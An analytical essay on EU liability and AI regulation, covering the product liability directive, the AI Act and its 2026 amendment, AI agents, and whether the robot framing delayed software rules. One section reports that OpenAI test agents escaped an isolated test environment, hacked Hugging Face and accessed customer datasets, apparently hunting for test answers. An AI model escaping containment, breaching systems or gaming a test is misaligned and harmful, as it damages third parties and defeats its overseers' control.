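The directive contains little of what the Parliament requested in 2017. Manufacturers are liable without fault for defects, but national law still governs the liability of nursing homes and other operators. The directive does not require insurance, though the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect from anyone. The directive comes closest to the risk management approach in the weight it gives to control. A manufacturer that can still update a product remains responsible for much of what the software does after the sale.

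The directive also bans limits on liability, including those the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider for people who paid into a robot's fund. The 1985 directive had let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Germany adopted such a cap. Removing this option matters for software because thousands of products may run on one defective model.

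### When the new rules apply

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so as of 5 December nobody could yet have a claim under it. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products that reached the market before 9 December. As published, neither directive covers products that reach the market on 9 December itself.

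If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The old rules will remain important for years. If the care robot reached the market in 2025, the patient whose arm it breaks in 2028 will probably have to rely on them. The date a program reached the market is less certain, because its developer may change it every week. Under the new directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and an update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. An AI agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major update, but not after minor fixes. Its developer and a victim might well disagree about which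 updates were major.

### A broken arm, lost files and lost money

The patient with the broken arm gains the most from the change. Under the 1985 directive she could claim for her injury, but the manufacturer had two promising defences against a claim about learned behaviour. It could try to prove that the defect probably arose after the robot went on sale, or argue that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

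The 2024 directive removes the first defence where the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn when judging its safety. According to one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product does. This is almost a direct reply to the concern the Parliament raised in 2017. The second defence survives, although member states can restrict it. It may be hard to use for learning machines, because engineers have long known that such machines can learn the wrong thing.

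The patient's claim also becomes easier to prove. Once she has shown that it is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as the record of how the grip changed. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and a robot that breaks someone's arm while lifting her seems a good example. Where the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the robot was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her injury. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

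If the defect is in a model from another company, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if a hacker takes control of the robot through a security hole, provided the hole made the robot defective.

In the second case, a program for organizing photographs deletes a woman's family pictures, and a specialist charges her €300 to recover them. Under the 1985 directive, she would have had to persuade a court that the program was a product and that the pictures were property. Even then she would have lost, because the directive excluded property damage below 500 ECU. The new directive has no such threshold, and it covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of recovery. If she can download the pictures again at no cost, she has no material loss to claim for. If they are permanently lost, national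 law decides whether she can recover anything for their sentimental value.

The directive covers the loss of data, but it excludes any data used for professional purposes because the legislators feared too many lawsuits. Suppose faulty software in an electric heater starts a fire, which destroys a laptop that a woman uses both at home and for her business. She can claim for the laptop, because it is separate from the defective heater, and for the family pictures on it, but not for her clients' files.

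If an AI agent that pays a small company's bills sends €50,000 to a fraudster who submitted a false invoice, the company has no claim under either the 1985 directive or the new one. The new directive compensates only human beings and excludes purely economic loss. The company will have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier, which may limit the supplier's liability, or on national rules about fault.

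A private person who loses money is in much the same position. The man whose program emptied his bank account has suffered no injury or property damage. He has probably not lost any data either, since the bank's records correctly show that his money is gone. EU payments law can require a bank to refund a payment its customer did not authorize, but the bank may reply that he authorized the program to make payments.

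| Harm | Claim under the 1985 directive | Claim under the 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot breaks a patient's arm | Yes, but weak if the robot learned the dangerous grip after the sale | Yes, with easier proof and fewer defences |
| Program destroys a consumer's files | Doubtful | Yes |
| Program destroys a firm's files | No | No |
| AI agent loses a firm's money | No | No |
| AI agent empties a consumer's bank account | No | No |

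The directive also does not treat a privacy violation or discrimination as enough for a claim. Someone who is denied a loan because a bank's program discriminates against women must use other laws. The EU has accepted that a program without a body can be a defective product, but except for private data, the directive covers only the kinds of harm that people associate with physical things. Legislators had reasons for this limit, since a faulty trading program can cost thousands of investors money at once, and strict liability for all of their losses could bankrupt a company over a single mistake. The robot framing therefore only partly explains why the man with the empty account has no claim, because the directive would also exclude his loss if a physical robot had made the payment.

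### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped with some of these losses. It would have applied to any kind of damage that a country's fault rules already covered, and both companies and individuals could have used it. Its effect would have varied by country. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by fault, while German law usually does so only in special cases.

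The proposal dealt with proof and would not have introduced strict liability. Its two main provisions would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, required courts to presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system did.

For example, suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and neglects a legal duty to check its training data for bias. A woman who loses a job because of a low ranking can prove the neglect, but not that it lowered her ranking, since that would require explaining how the model works. If the neglect was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court would have presumed that it did, and the company could have tried to prove otherwise.

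The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so later that year. It said it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the member states. The announcement came on the last day of a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticized European regulation of technology. Some critics suspected that the Commission had given in to American pressure, which the Commission denied.

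Voss, who was also the rapporteur for this proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that it would leave a "Wild West" in which large technology companies benefited from legal uncertainty. Consumer organizations also objected, because the people who most need help proving a claim have no contract with an AI company and no access to its records. A 2024 study for the Parliament had instead recommended a directly applicable regulation that covered software in general.

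Industry groups welcomed the withdrawal. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who handled the proposal in the Parliament's consumer protection committee, had already called it premature and unnecessary. Those who wanted to wait argued that the EU had just adopted a new product liability directive and the AI Act, and that nobody yet knew what gaps they would leave. The proposal would have set only minimum rules, so companies would still have faced different laws in each country.

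The argument for waiting would have been more convincing if the product liability directive had covered the same harms as the proposal. The directive excludes claims for discrimination and financial loss, so experience with it can't show much about them. But the proposal's supporters sometimes overstated its power. The firm that paid the false invoice would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, and it would have gained nothing in a country whose fault rules exclude purely financial loss.

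### The Hugging Face break-in and the California suit

In July 2026, software agents caused a kind of harm that the European debate about robots had mostly overlooked. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole.

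About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The new EU directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It compensates only human beings, and it treats the destruction of data differently from a leak.

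California sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that OpenAI, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing of models is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with a community's shared rights. The classic examples are physical, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California is treating everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer as the affected community.

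California's argument about foreseeability is almost the reverse of the European Parliament's in 2017. The Parliament feared that nobody would be liable for a machine's unpredictable behaviour. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These allegations are compatible, because a developer can foresee that a model may cause harm without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

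California is suing mainly to change what OpenAI does. It wants court orders to end the alleged practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The state is not seeking damages on behalf of Hugging Face, and because it is not suing for negligence, it avoids the economic loss rule.

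OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that the company also pointed to its technical reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued over the same break-in in September, under California's computer crime law. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely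 without merit".

The law on autonomous AI bars arguments like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It applies to both programs and robots. But it does not create strict liability, because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Some lawyers want to go further. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a suitable rule, strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. A company that uses explosives must pay for the damage they cause even if it took every precaution, because care cannot remove all of the danger. Porcaro thinks care cannot remove all of the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure either. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according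 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Under Porcaro's proposal, victims would not have to prove what OpenAI should have done differently. But courts developed the rule it relies on for dangers such as blasting, and the rule's standard formulations cover harm to people and physical property. The rule would fit a case in which an AI agent shut down a hospital's ventilators better than one in which agents copied a company's datasets.

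## How European law came to cover algorithms, AI systems and models

While the press focused on robots, the EU was already regulating software that had no physical body. In 2014 it adopted MiFID II, a directive on financial markets with an article on algorithmic trading. Two years later it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has an article on fully automated decisions. The AI Act of 2024 covers far more software than either, but it took most of its structure from EU laws on products such as toys and machinery. Its rules on general-purpose models were added late.

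### Trading algorithms

Article 17 of MiFID II, reproduced in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to keep its systems within set limits and prevent them from sending erroneous orders. The firm must also test and monitor the systems, plan for their failure and tell regulators that it uses them. Regulators can ask for a description of its trading strategies. A high-frequency trader must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including those it cancels. In 2017 the European Parliament wanted advanced robots to keep a similar record in a "black box".

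The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that trading is algorithmic if a program sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person then authorizes the order. A program that only points out an opportunity to a trader is not covered. ESMA's definition is broader than the definition of an autonomous weapon in the UN talks, which can exclude software that produces a list of targets if an officer approves the list.

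The controls are meant to prevent mistakes like the one Citigroup made on 2 May 2022. The bank processed an order for $444 billion instead of $58 million, which led to $1.4 billion in mistaken sell orders, according to Malay Mail (2024). British regulators, who had kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit, fined the bank's London firm in May 2024 for failings that included this mistake. Two days later the German regulator BaFin fined another Citigroup firm €12,975,000 because its algorithmic trading systems lacked effective limits and controls against erroneous orders.

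ESMA distinguishes a "soft block", a warning that a trader can override, from a "hard block", which the trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA also expects them to check the size of a whole order as well as the small orders an algorithm splits it into, since an absurdly large order could otherwise get through as thousands of ordinary ones.

A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for following the rules, so attribution applies in financial regulation too. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. But MiFID II's trading rules apply only to financial firms, so they did not require the hard block on large payments that would have helped the man whose program emptied his bank account.

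### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a bank's website rejects a woman's loan application without any employee looking at it, for example, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

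The right has exceptions. A company may make a fully automated decision if it needs one to enter into or perform a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The bank will probably rely on the contract exception, in which case the woman cannot refuse the automated decision but still gets the human review.

The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "reject" whenever the program recommends it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

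A 1995 directive already contained a right similar to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, so Article 22 did not come from the debate about robots. EU lawmakers had been dealing with automated decisions for more than twenty years when the Parliament voted on its robotics resolution. The GDPR protects only individuals, though, so a garden centre whose program orders too many pumps cannot rely on it.

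### From "robotics" to "artificial intelligence"

The vocabulary of the EU's general policy on AI changed in April 2018. On 10 April, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the other member states signed later. The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April. According to Stix's (2021) survey of EU policy, the strategy aimed to increase Europe's technological capacity and use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework.

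The strategy treated robots as one kind of AI, which could exist purely as software, as in a voice assistant or search engine, or inside a device such as a robot, car or drone. The Commission was also now asking about bias as well as liability, which had dominated the robot debate. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018) quotes its plan to find out whether AI raised new issues "related to liability or potentially biased decision-making". Bias is mostly a problem of software, such as a program that scores loan applicants.

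Money and competition probably had as much to do with the change as legal theory. The Commission planned to invest €1.5 billion in AI research and innovation from 2018 to 2020, an increase of 70 percent. Stix describes European worries about falling behind and hopes that "ethical AI" would distinguish Europe from the United States and China. SPARC, the robotics partnership, appears in the survey as one initiative among many. As late as March 2018, an EU ethics group put robotics beside AI in the title of a statement, "Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems".

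The Commission then appointed 52 experts, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. They were voluntary, like the Parliament's 2017 code for robotics engineers, but they were meant for anyone who developed or used AI, including developers of software such as payment programs.

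In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper setting out options for a future law on AI. The Commission found that EU safety law covered products but generally not services, and that it was unclear whether the law covered software sold on its own. It proposed strict requirements for AI only if both the sector and the use were risky. A hospital's appointment system would not normally qualify, because healthcare is a risky sector but scheduling errors rarely injure anyone. But AI used for recruitment, or to identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, would always count as high-risk.

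### The design of the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* introduces AI as "a fast evolving family of technologies" with uses across industry and society. The proposal regulated these technologies mainly by each system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind, as stated in places such as the instructions and sales material.

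A few purposes would be illegal, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A system would be high-risk if it was a product that EU law already regulated, or a safety component of one, or if its purpose was on a separate list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an outline of the law as it now stands, gives examples of high-risk uses, including robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the only duty would be to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Most systems would have no new duties.

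Before a company sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, it has to assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, make the program keep logs, write instructions and allow for human oversight. It then confirms that the program meets the requirements, in this case without an outside inspector, and attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles. If the company follows official European standards, known as harmonised standards, the authorities presume that it has met the requirements those standards cover. Afterwards it must keep monitoring the program, and the authorities can order the program off the market.

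The same technique can sort spam or reject job applicants. Regulating by purpose lets the law impose requirements on the hiring tool's developer without needlessly imposing them on the spam filter's developer.

The 2021 proposal was poorly suited to models with no single purpose. Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. One customer uses the model to write advertisements, another uses it to summarize meetings, and a small firm builds a recruitment program on it. Because the model's developer did not intend any high-risk use, the small firm would have carried nearly all the duties under the proposal. But the small firm never saw the training data and cannot retrain the model. If the model is biased against older applicants, every firm that builds a recruitment program on it might discover the bias, but none could remove it at its source. Lilian Edwards, a professor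 of internet law, made a related criticism in 2022, pointing out that many parties are involved in bringing AI to its users, while the proposal concentrated on the provider of the finished system.

A list of high-risk purposes would have entirely missed some risks that come from a model's abilities, such as the ability to find and exploit security holes.

### Where the design came from

The AI Act's design came from the EU's older product law. In 1985 the EU's predecessor adopted the "New Approach". Under this method, legislation sets essential safety requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers declare that their products comply. It was applied to toys in 1988 and machinery in 1989, and the EU updated the system in 2008. The CE mark, harmonised standards and "notified bodies" (the outside inspectors that some products need) all come from this system.

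*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, described the proposal as a patchwork that joined product safety rules from the 1980s to fundamental rights, surveillance and consumer law. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit later argued that product safety rules are a poor way to protect fundamental rights. An inspector can measure how hard a machine grips, but there is no comparable test for whether an exam-scoring program treats pupils fairly.

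The 2017 resolution contributed little to this structure. It mainly requested liability rules, insurance, a compensation fund, a robot register and a new agency. The AI Act has a public database of high-risk systems and an AI Office inside the Commission, which loosely resemble the requested register and agency. But EU product law already had databases, and the AI Office was created chiefly to supervise general-purpose models. Robots appear in the Act's recitals as an example, alongside medical systems that help with diagnosis. Legislators wanted increasingly autonomous robots in factories and in care to work safely.

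The robot debate may still have helped indirectly by getting members of the Parliament used to legislating on AI. Product law has a limitation similar to that of the robot framing, because it suits a finished object with a known function and an identifiable manufacturer, such as a lift or a care robot. The Commission could therefore write a proposal that dealt poorly with general-purpose models without having robots in mind.

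### General-purpose models enter the negotiations

The member states first took up general-purpose AI systems in November 2021, when Slovenia chaired their negotiations. Its draft would largely have exempted these systems, leaving the duties with whoever gave one a high-risk purpose. France, which chaired next, moved towards regulating them. In December 2022 the Council agreed that general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses should meet adapted versions of the high-risk requirements. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier, so the discussion was already well under way when ChatGPT accelerated it.

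The Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and register them, whatever the models were later used for. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers. All three wanted to protect European companies, and France and Germany had promising model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

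The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Act's timetable, describes the result as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

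### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that could pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Running together, 10,000 chips that each carried out 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and by six. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to show that the model does not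 pose systemic risk despite its size.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk, because the relationship between the two keeps changing. Better methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. A model can also perform better when it uses more computation to answer a question, but the threshold counts only computation used in training. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities may become apparent only when the model is finished or in use.

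The Act allows for some of Hooker's criticism. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it based on other criteria, such as the number of users. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in this designation. These powers make the presumption easier to defend, provided the Commission looks for dangerous models below the threshold.

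### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act now applies, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it was the first substantive amendment to the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
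| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and general enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses on the separate list, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
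| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The requirements for listed uses had been due on 2 August 2026 but were delayed, mainly because companies had no finished standards to follow. The Commission had asked for standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

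Critics attack the amendment from opposite sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and meant to give the EU more time. Civil rights groups had complained that the Commission's wider package of digital reforms weakened people's protection. The legislators replied in the amendment's recitals that enforcing requirements without standards would raise costs unjustifiably, and that they had not lowered protection. The first point is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept for someone whom a recruitment program unfairly rejects in 2027, because the requirements will not protect her.

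The delay may also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of it. A company that launches a recruitment program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years. The exemption suits machines, which manufacturers often leave unchanged for a long time. Software changes more often, so many programs will probably lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

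In another amendment, legislators moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the machinery regulation, and told the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. The regulation usually covers industrial and warehouse robots, but a care robot that counts as a medical device stays under the Act's main rules. As a result, the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI now focus somewhat more on software and somewhat less on robots than they did in 2024.

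The new ban on sexual images covers systems intended to produce them, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly do so if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban because of its capabilities and lack of safeguards, though legislators did not forbid developers to build the underlying ability. This exception to regulating by intended purpose is narrow, but it shows that EU law can regulate a system with many purposes without first choosing one of them.

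### AI agents under the Act

The Act has no separate rules for AI agents. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a list of codes for inspection bodies, but this creates no special duties for agents. The Commission applies the rules on AI systems and general-purpose models to agents, though it describes its views as preliminary. It has also invited bids for work on testing the safety and security of agents.

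Under the AI Act, a shopping agent may not exploit an old person's confusion to do her significant harm, and an agent that telephones a restaurant must make clear that it is not human. When it announced guidelines on transparency, the European Commission (2026) named "chatbots and AI agents" together as systems that interact with people. Enforcement of these transparency rules began in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

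Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. One that ranks job applicants will have to meet the full requirements from December 2027. An agent that pays someone's bills probably will not, because making payments is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though the agent can empty the person's account. ESMA likewise notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, though trading firms are at least subject to MiFID II. The Commission must review the list every year and can propose additions.

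The purpose of a general agent is hard to determine. Suppose a small company buys an office assistant that can read email, fill in forms and use a browser, and then tells it to sort CVs. Because this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, the company legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This is reasonable in that only the company knew about the new use. But the company did not build the assistant and may not know that it has become a provider. The original provider must normally share information and technical access with the company, and since the 2026 amendment it can be fined if it does not. It can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance, which many providers will be tempted to do.

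*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent might learn from managers' choices and gradually start rejecting people who have worked part-time. A provider that cannot reconstruct when or why this happened cannot show that the agent still matches the version it assessed. The paper recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

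That advice is useful because an agent's permissions are easier to list than everything its model might do. The paper's conclusion means that a provider who wants to sell such an agent in 2028 needs better logs or an agent that learns less freely. It does not make these agents illegal today, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

The amendment also sets out who supervises agents. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the agent, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, regulated products and some financial uses. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the agent, and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office can demand access to systems it supervises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. If the start-up's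 agent fails, the two authorities may have to work out whether the model or the start-up's use of it caused the failure.

It is less clear whether the Act covers agents that never reach customers. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated test. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer could dispute that reading for a model it never intends to sell, although such a model can escape from a test as easily as one about to go on sale.

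## Did the robot framing delay attention to software agents and models?

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, five years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and the EU still has no separate rules for AI agents. One possible explanation for the delay is the time that legislators and legal scholars spent on care robots and electronic persons. Several researchers have made similar arguments, though they disagree about what the focus on robots distracted people from.

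### The claim and what it predicts

The strongest version of the claim starts from the fact that a machine with arms is easier to imagine and film than a program, so journalists write about robots and voters worry about them. Politicians respond to the voters, and because a parliament can take up only a few new subjects at a time, robots take the place on the agenda that software might have had. Officials then pay for studies of machines and write definitions that require a physical body. When software later causes serious harm, the government has no suitable definition, few experts to call on and no draft law.

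The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and a Cambridge research centre came close to this argument in 2018 in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. They warned that too much emphasis on humanoid robots and implausible AI "could overshadow issues that are already creating challenges today", such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. They thought misleading stories could influence policymakers both directly and through public opinion. A year later, in *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal worried that people who imagine AI with a body would think about armed robots instead of biased algorithms. Balkin had already warned lawyers against drawing too sharp a line between robots and other AI systems.

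These are warnings about what could happen. The Royal Society's report summarizes four workshops with more than 150 experts, and it does not identify any law that the robot framing delayed.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* made a different complaint. It criticized journalists who illustrate articles about AI risk with armed robots. The institute was concerned about a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, which would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to manipulate people or outsmart financial markets. The Royal Society wanted less discussion of such distant dangers and more of the algorithms already in use. A law against biased hiring programs would address the Royal Society's complaint but do almost nothing about the institute's.

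If the robot framing caused a serious delay, we should find that laws on software lag years behind the technology and that the robot debate can explain the lag. We should also find that official surveys and policy documents concentrate on robots, that the institutions that took up robots postponed work on software, and that countries that never debated electronic personhood acted sooner. There should also be plenty of rules for robots by now.

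### From GPT-3 to binding duties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | RoboLaw begins |
| February 2017 | The European Parliament adopts its resolution on robotics |
| April 2018 | The Commission's AI strategy treats robots as one kind of AI |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to selected developers |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2021 | The member states take up general-purpose AI systems |
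| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |

GPT-3 appeared more than two years after the Commission had stopped treating AI mainly as robots. Binding duties for general-purpose AI took effect 62 months after GPT-3. For the first 17 months, the member states had no text on general-purpose systems. They and the Parliament then negotiated for 25 months, and the EU took another 20 to formally adopt the Act and give companies time to prepare. The robot framing cannot explain the last 45 months, because legislators had by then begun debating general-purpose AI.

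That leaves at most 17 months, and probably fewer. Until November 2021 most developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, so few people in government would have tried it. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt poorly with such models, but it took its structure from product law, not the robot debate.

The robot framing could also have done harm earlier, by keeping lawyers from developing the ideas they would need in 2021. If the Parliament's legal affairs committee had spent 2015 on software, it might have been quicker to see the problem of one model inside thousands of products. But the lawyers who had studied software agents since 1992 had not worked out this problem either. They mostly wrote about a program with an owner and a task, such as managing a trust or ordering paper.

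The possible delay is longer for software agents. About six years passed between the start of RoboLaw and the Commission's AI strategy, and during that time the EU's main legal work under the heading of robotics concerned machines that could injure people. Six years is an upper limit, because the EU also adopted rules on algorithmic trading and automated decisions in the same period. The people writing about robots also knew about software. In January 2017, Delvaux opened her report to the full Parliament with "robots, bots, androids and other manifestations of artificial intelligence", which treats robots as one example of AI.

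### What the Commission asked Europeans

The EU's opinion surveys are good evidence of what some officials had in mind. In 2012 the European Commission's department for information technology paid for face-to-face interviews with 26,751 people in the 27 member states, partly as market research for the robotics industry, which the Commission was funding. According to the introduction to the Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), officials wanted to understand public opinion so that they could "improve the image of robots" and make people readier to accept them.

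Interviewers first read out a description of a robot, which *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, by Gnambs and Appel, quotes as a machine that can "assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance or instruction". A program that pays bills nearly fits that description, but the examples that followed were a factory helper, a robot cleaner and a machine that searches for survivors after a disaster, so hardly anyone would have thought of a program.

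The Commission repeated the survey in late 2014 and March 2017. Gnambs and Appel combined the answers to three questions into an overall rating from 0 to 9, and reported separately how comfortable people felt about a robot helping them at work.

| Survey | Subject | Overall rating of robots | Comfort with a robot's help at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robots | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 2014 | "Autonomous systems" | 6.0 | 5.0 |
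| 2017 | Digital technologies, robots and AI | 5.8 | 4.2 |

In 2012, 70 percent of people had a positive view of robots, according to European Sources Online. The figure was 88 percent among people with some experience of robots and 68 percent among the rest. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* reports that the overall figure had fallen to 64 percent by late 2014. The largest change was in attitudes to robots at work, between 2014 and 2017. This is consistent with the Parliament's close votes on robot taxes and basic income, held a few weeks before the 2017 interviews. Attitudes to driverless cars and robot surgery warmed slightly over the same years but remained much cooler than attitudes to robots at work.

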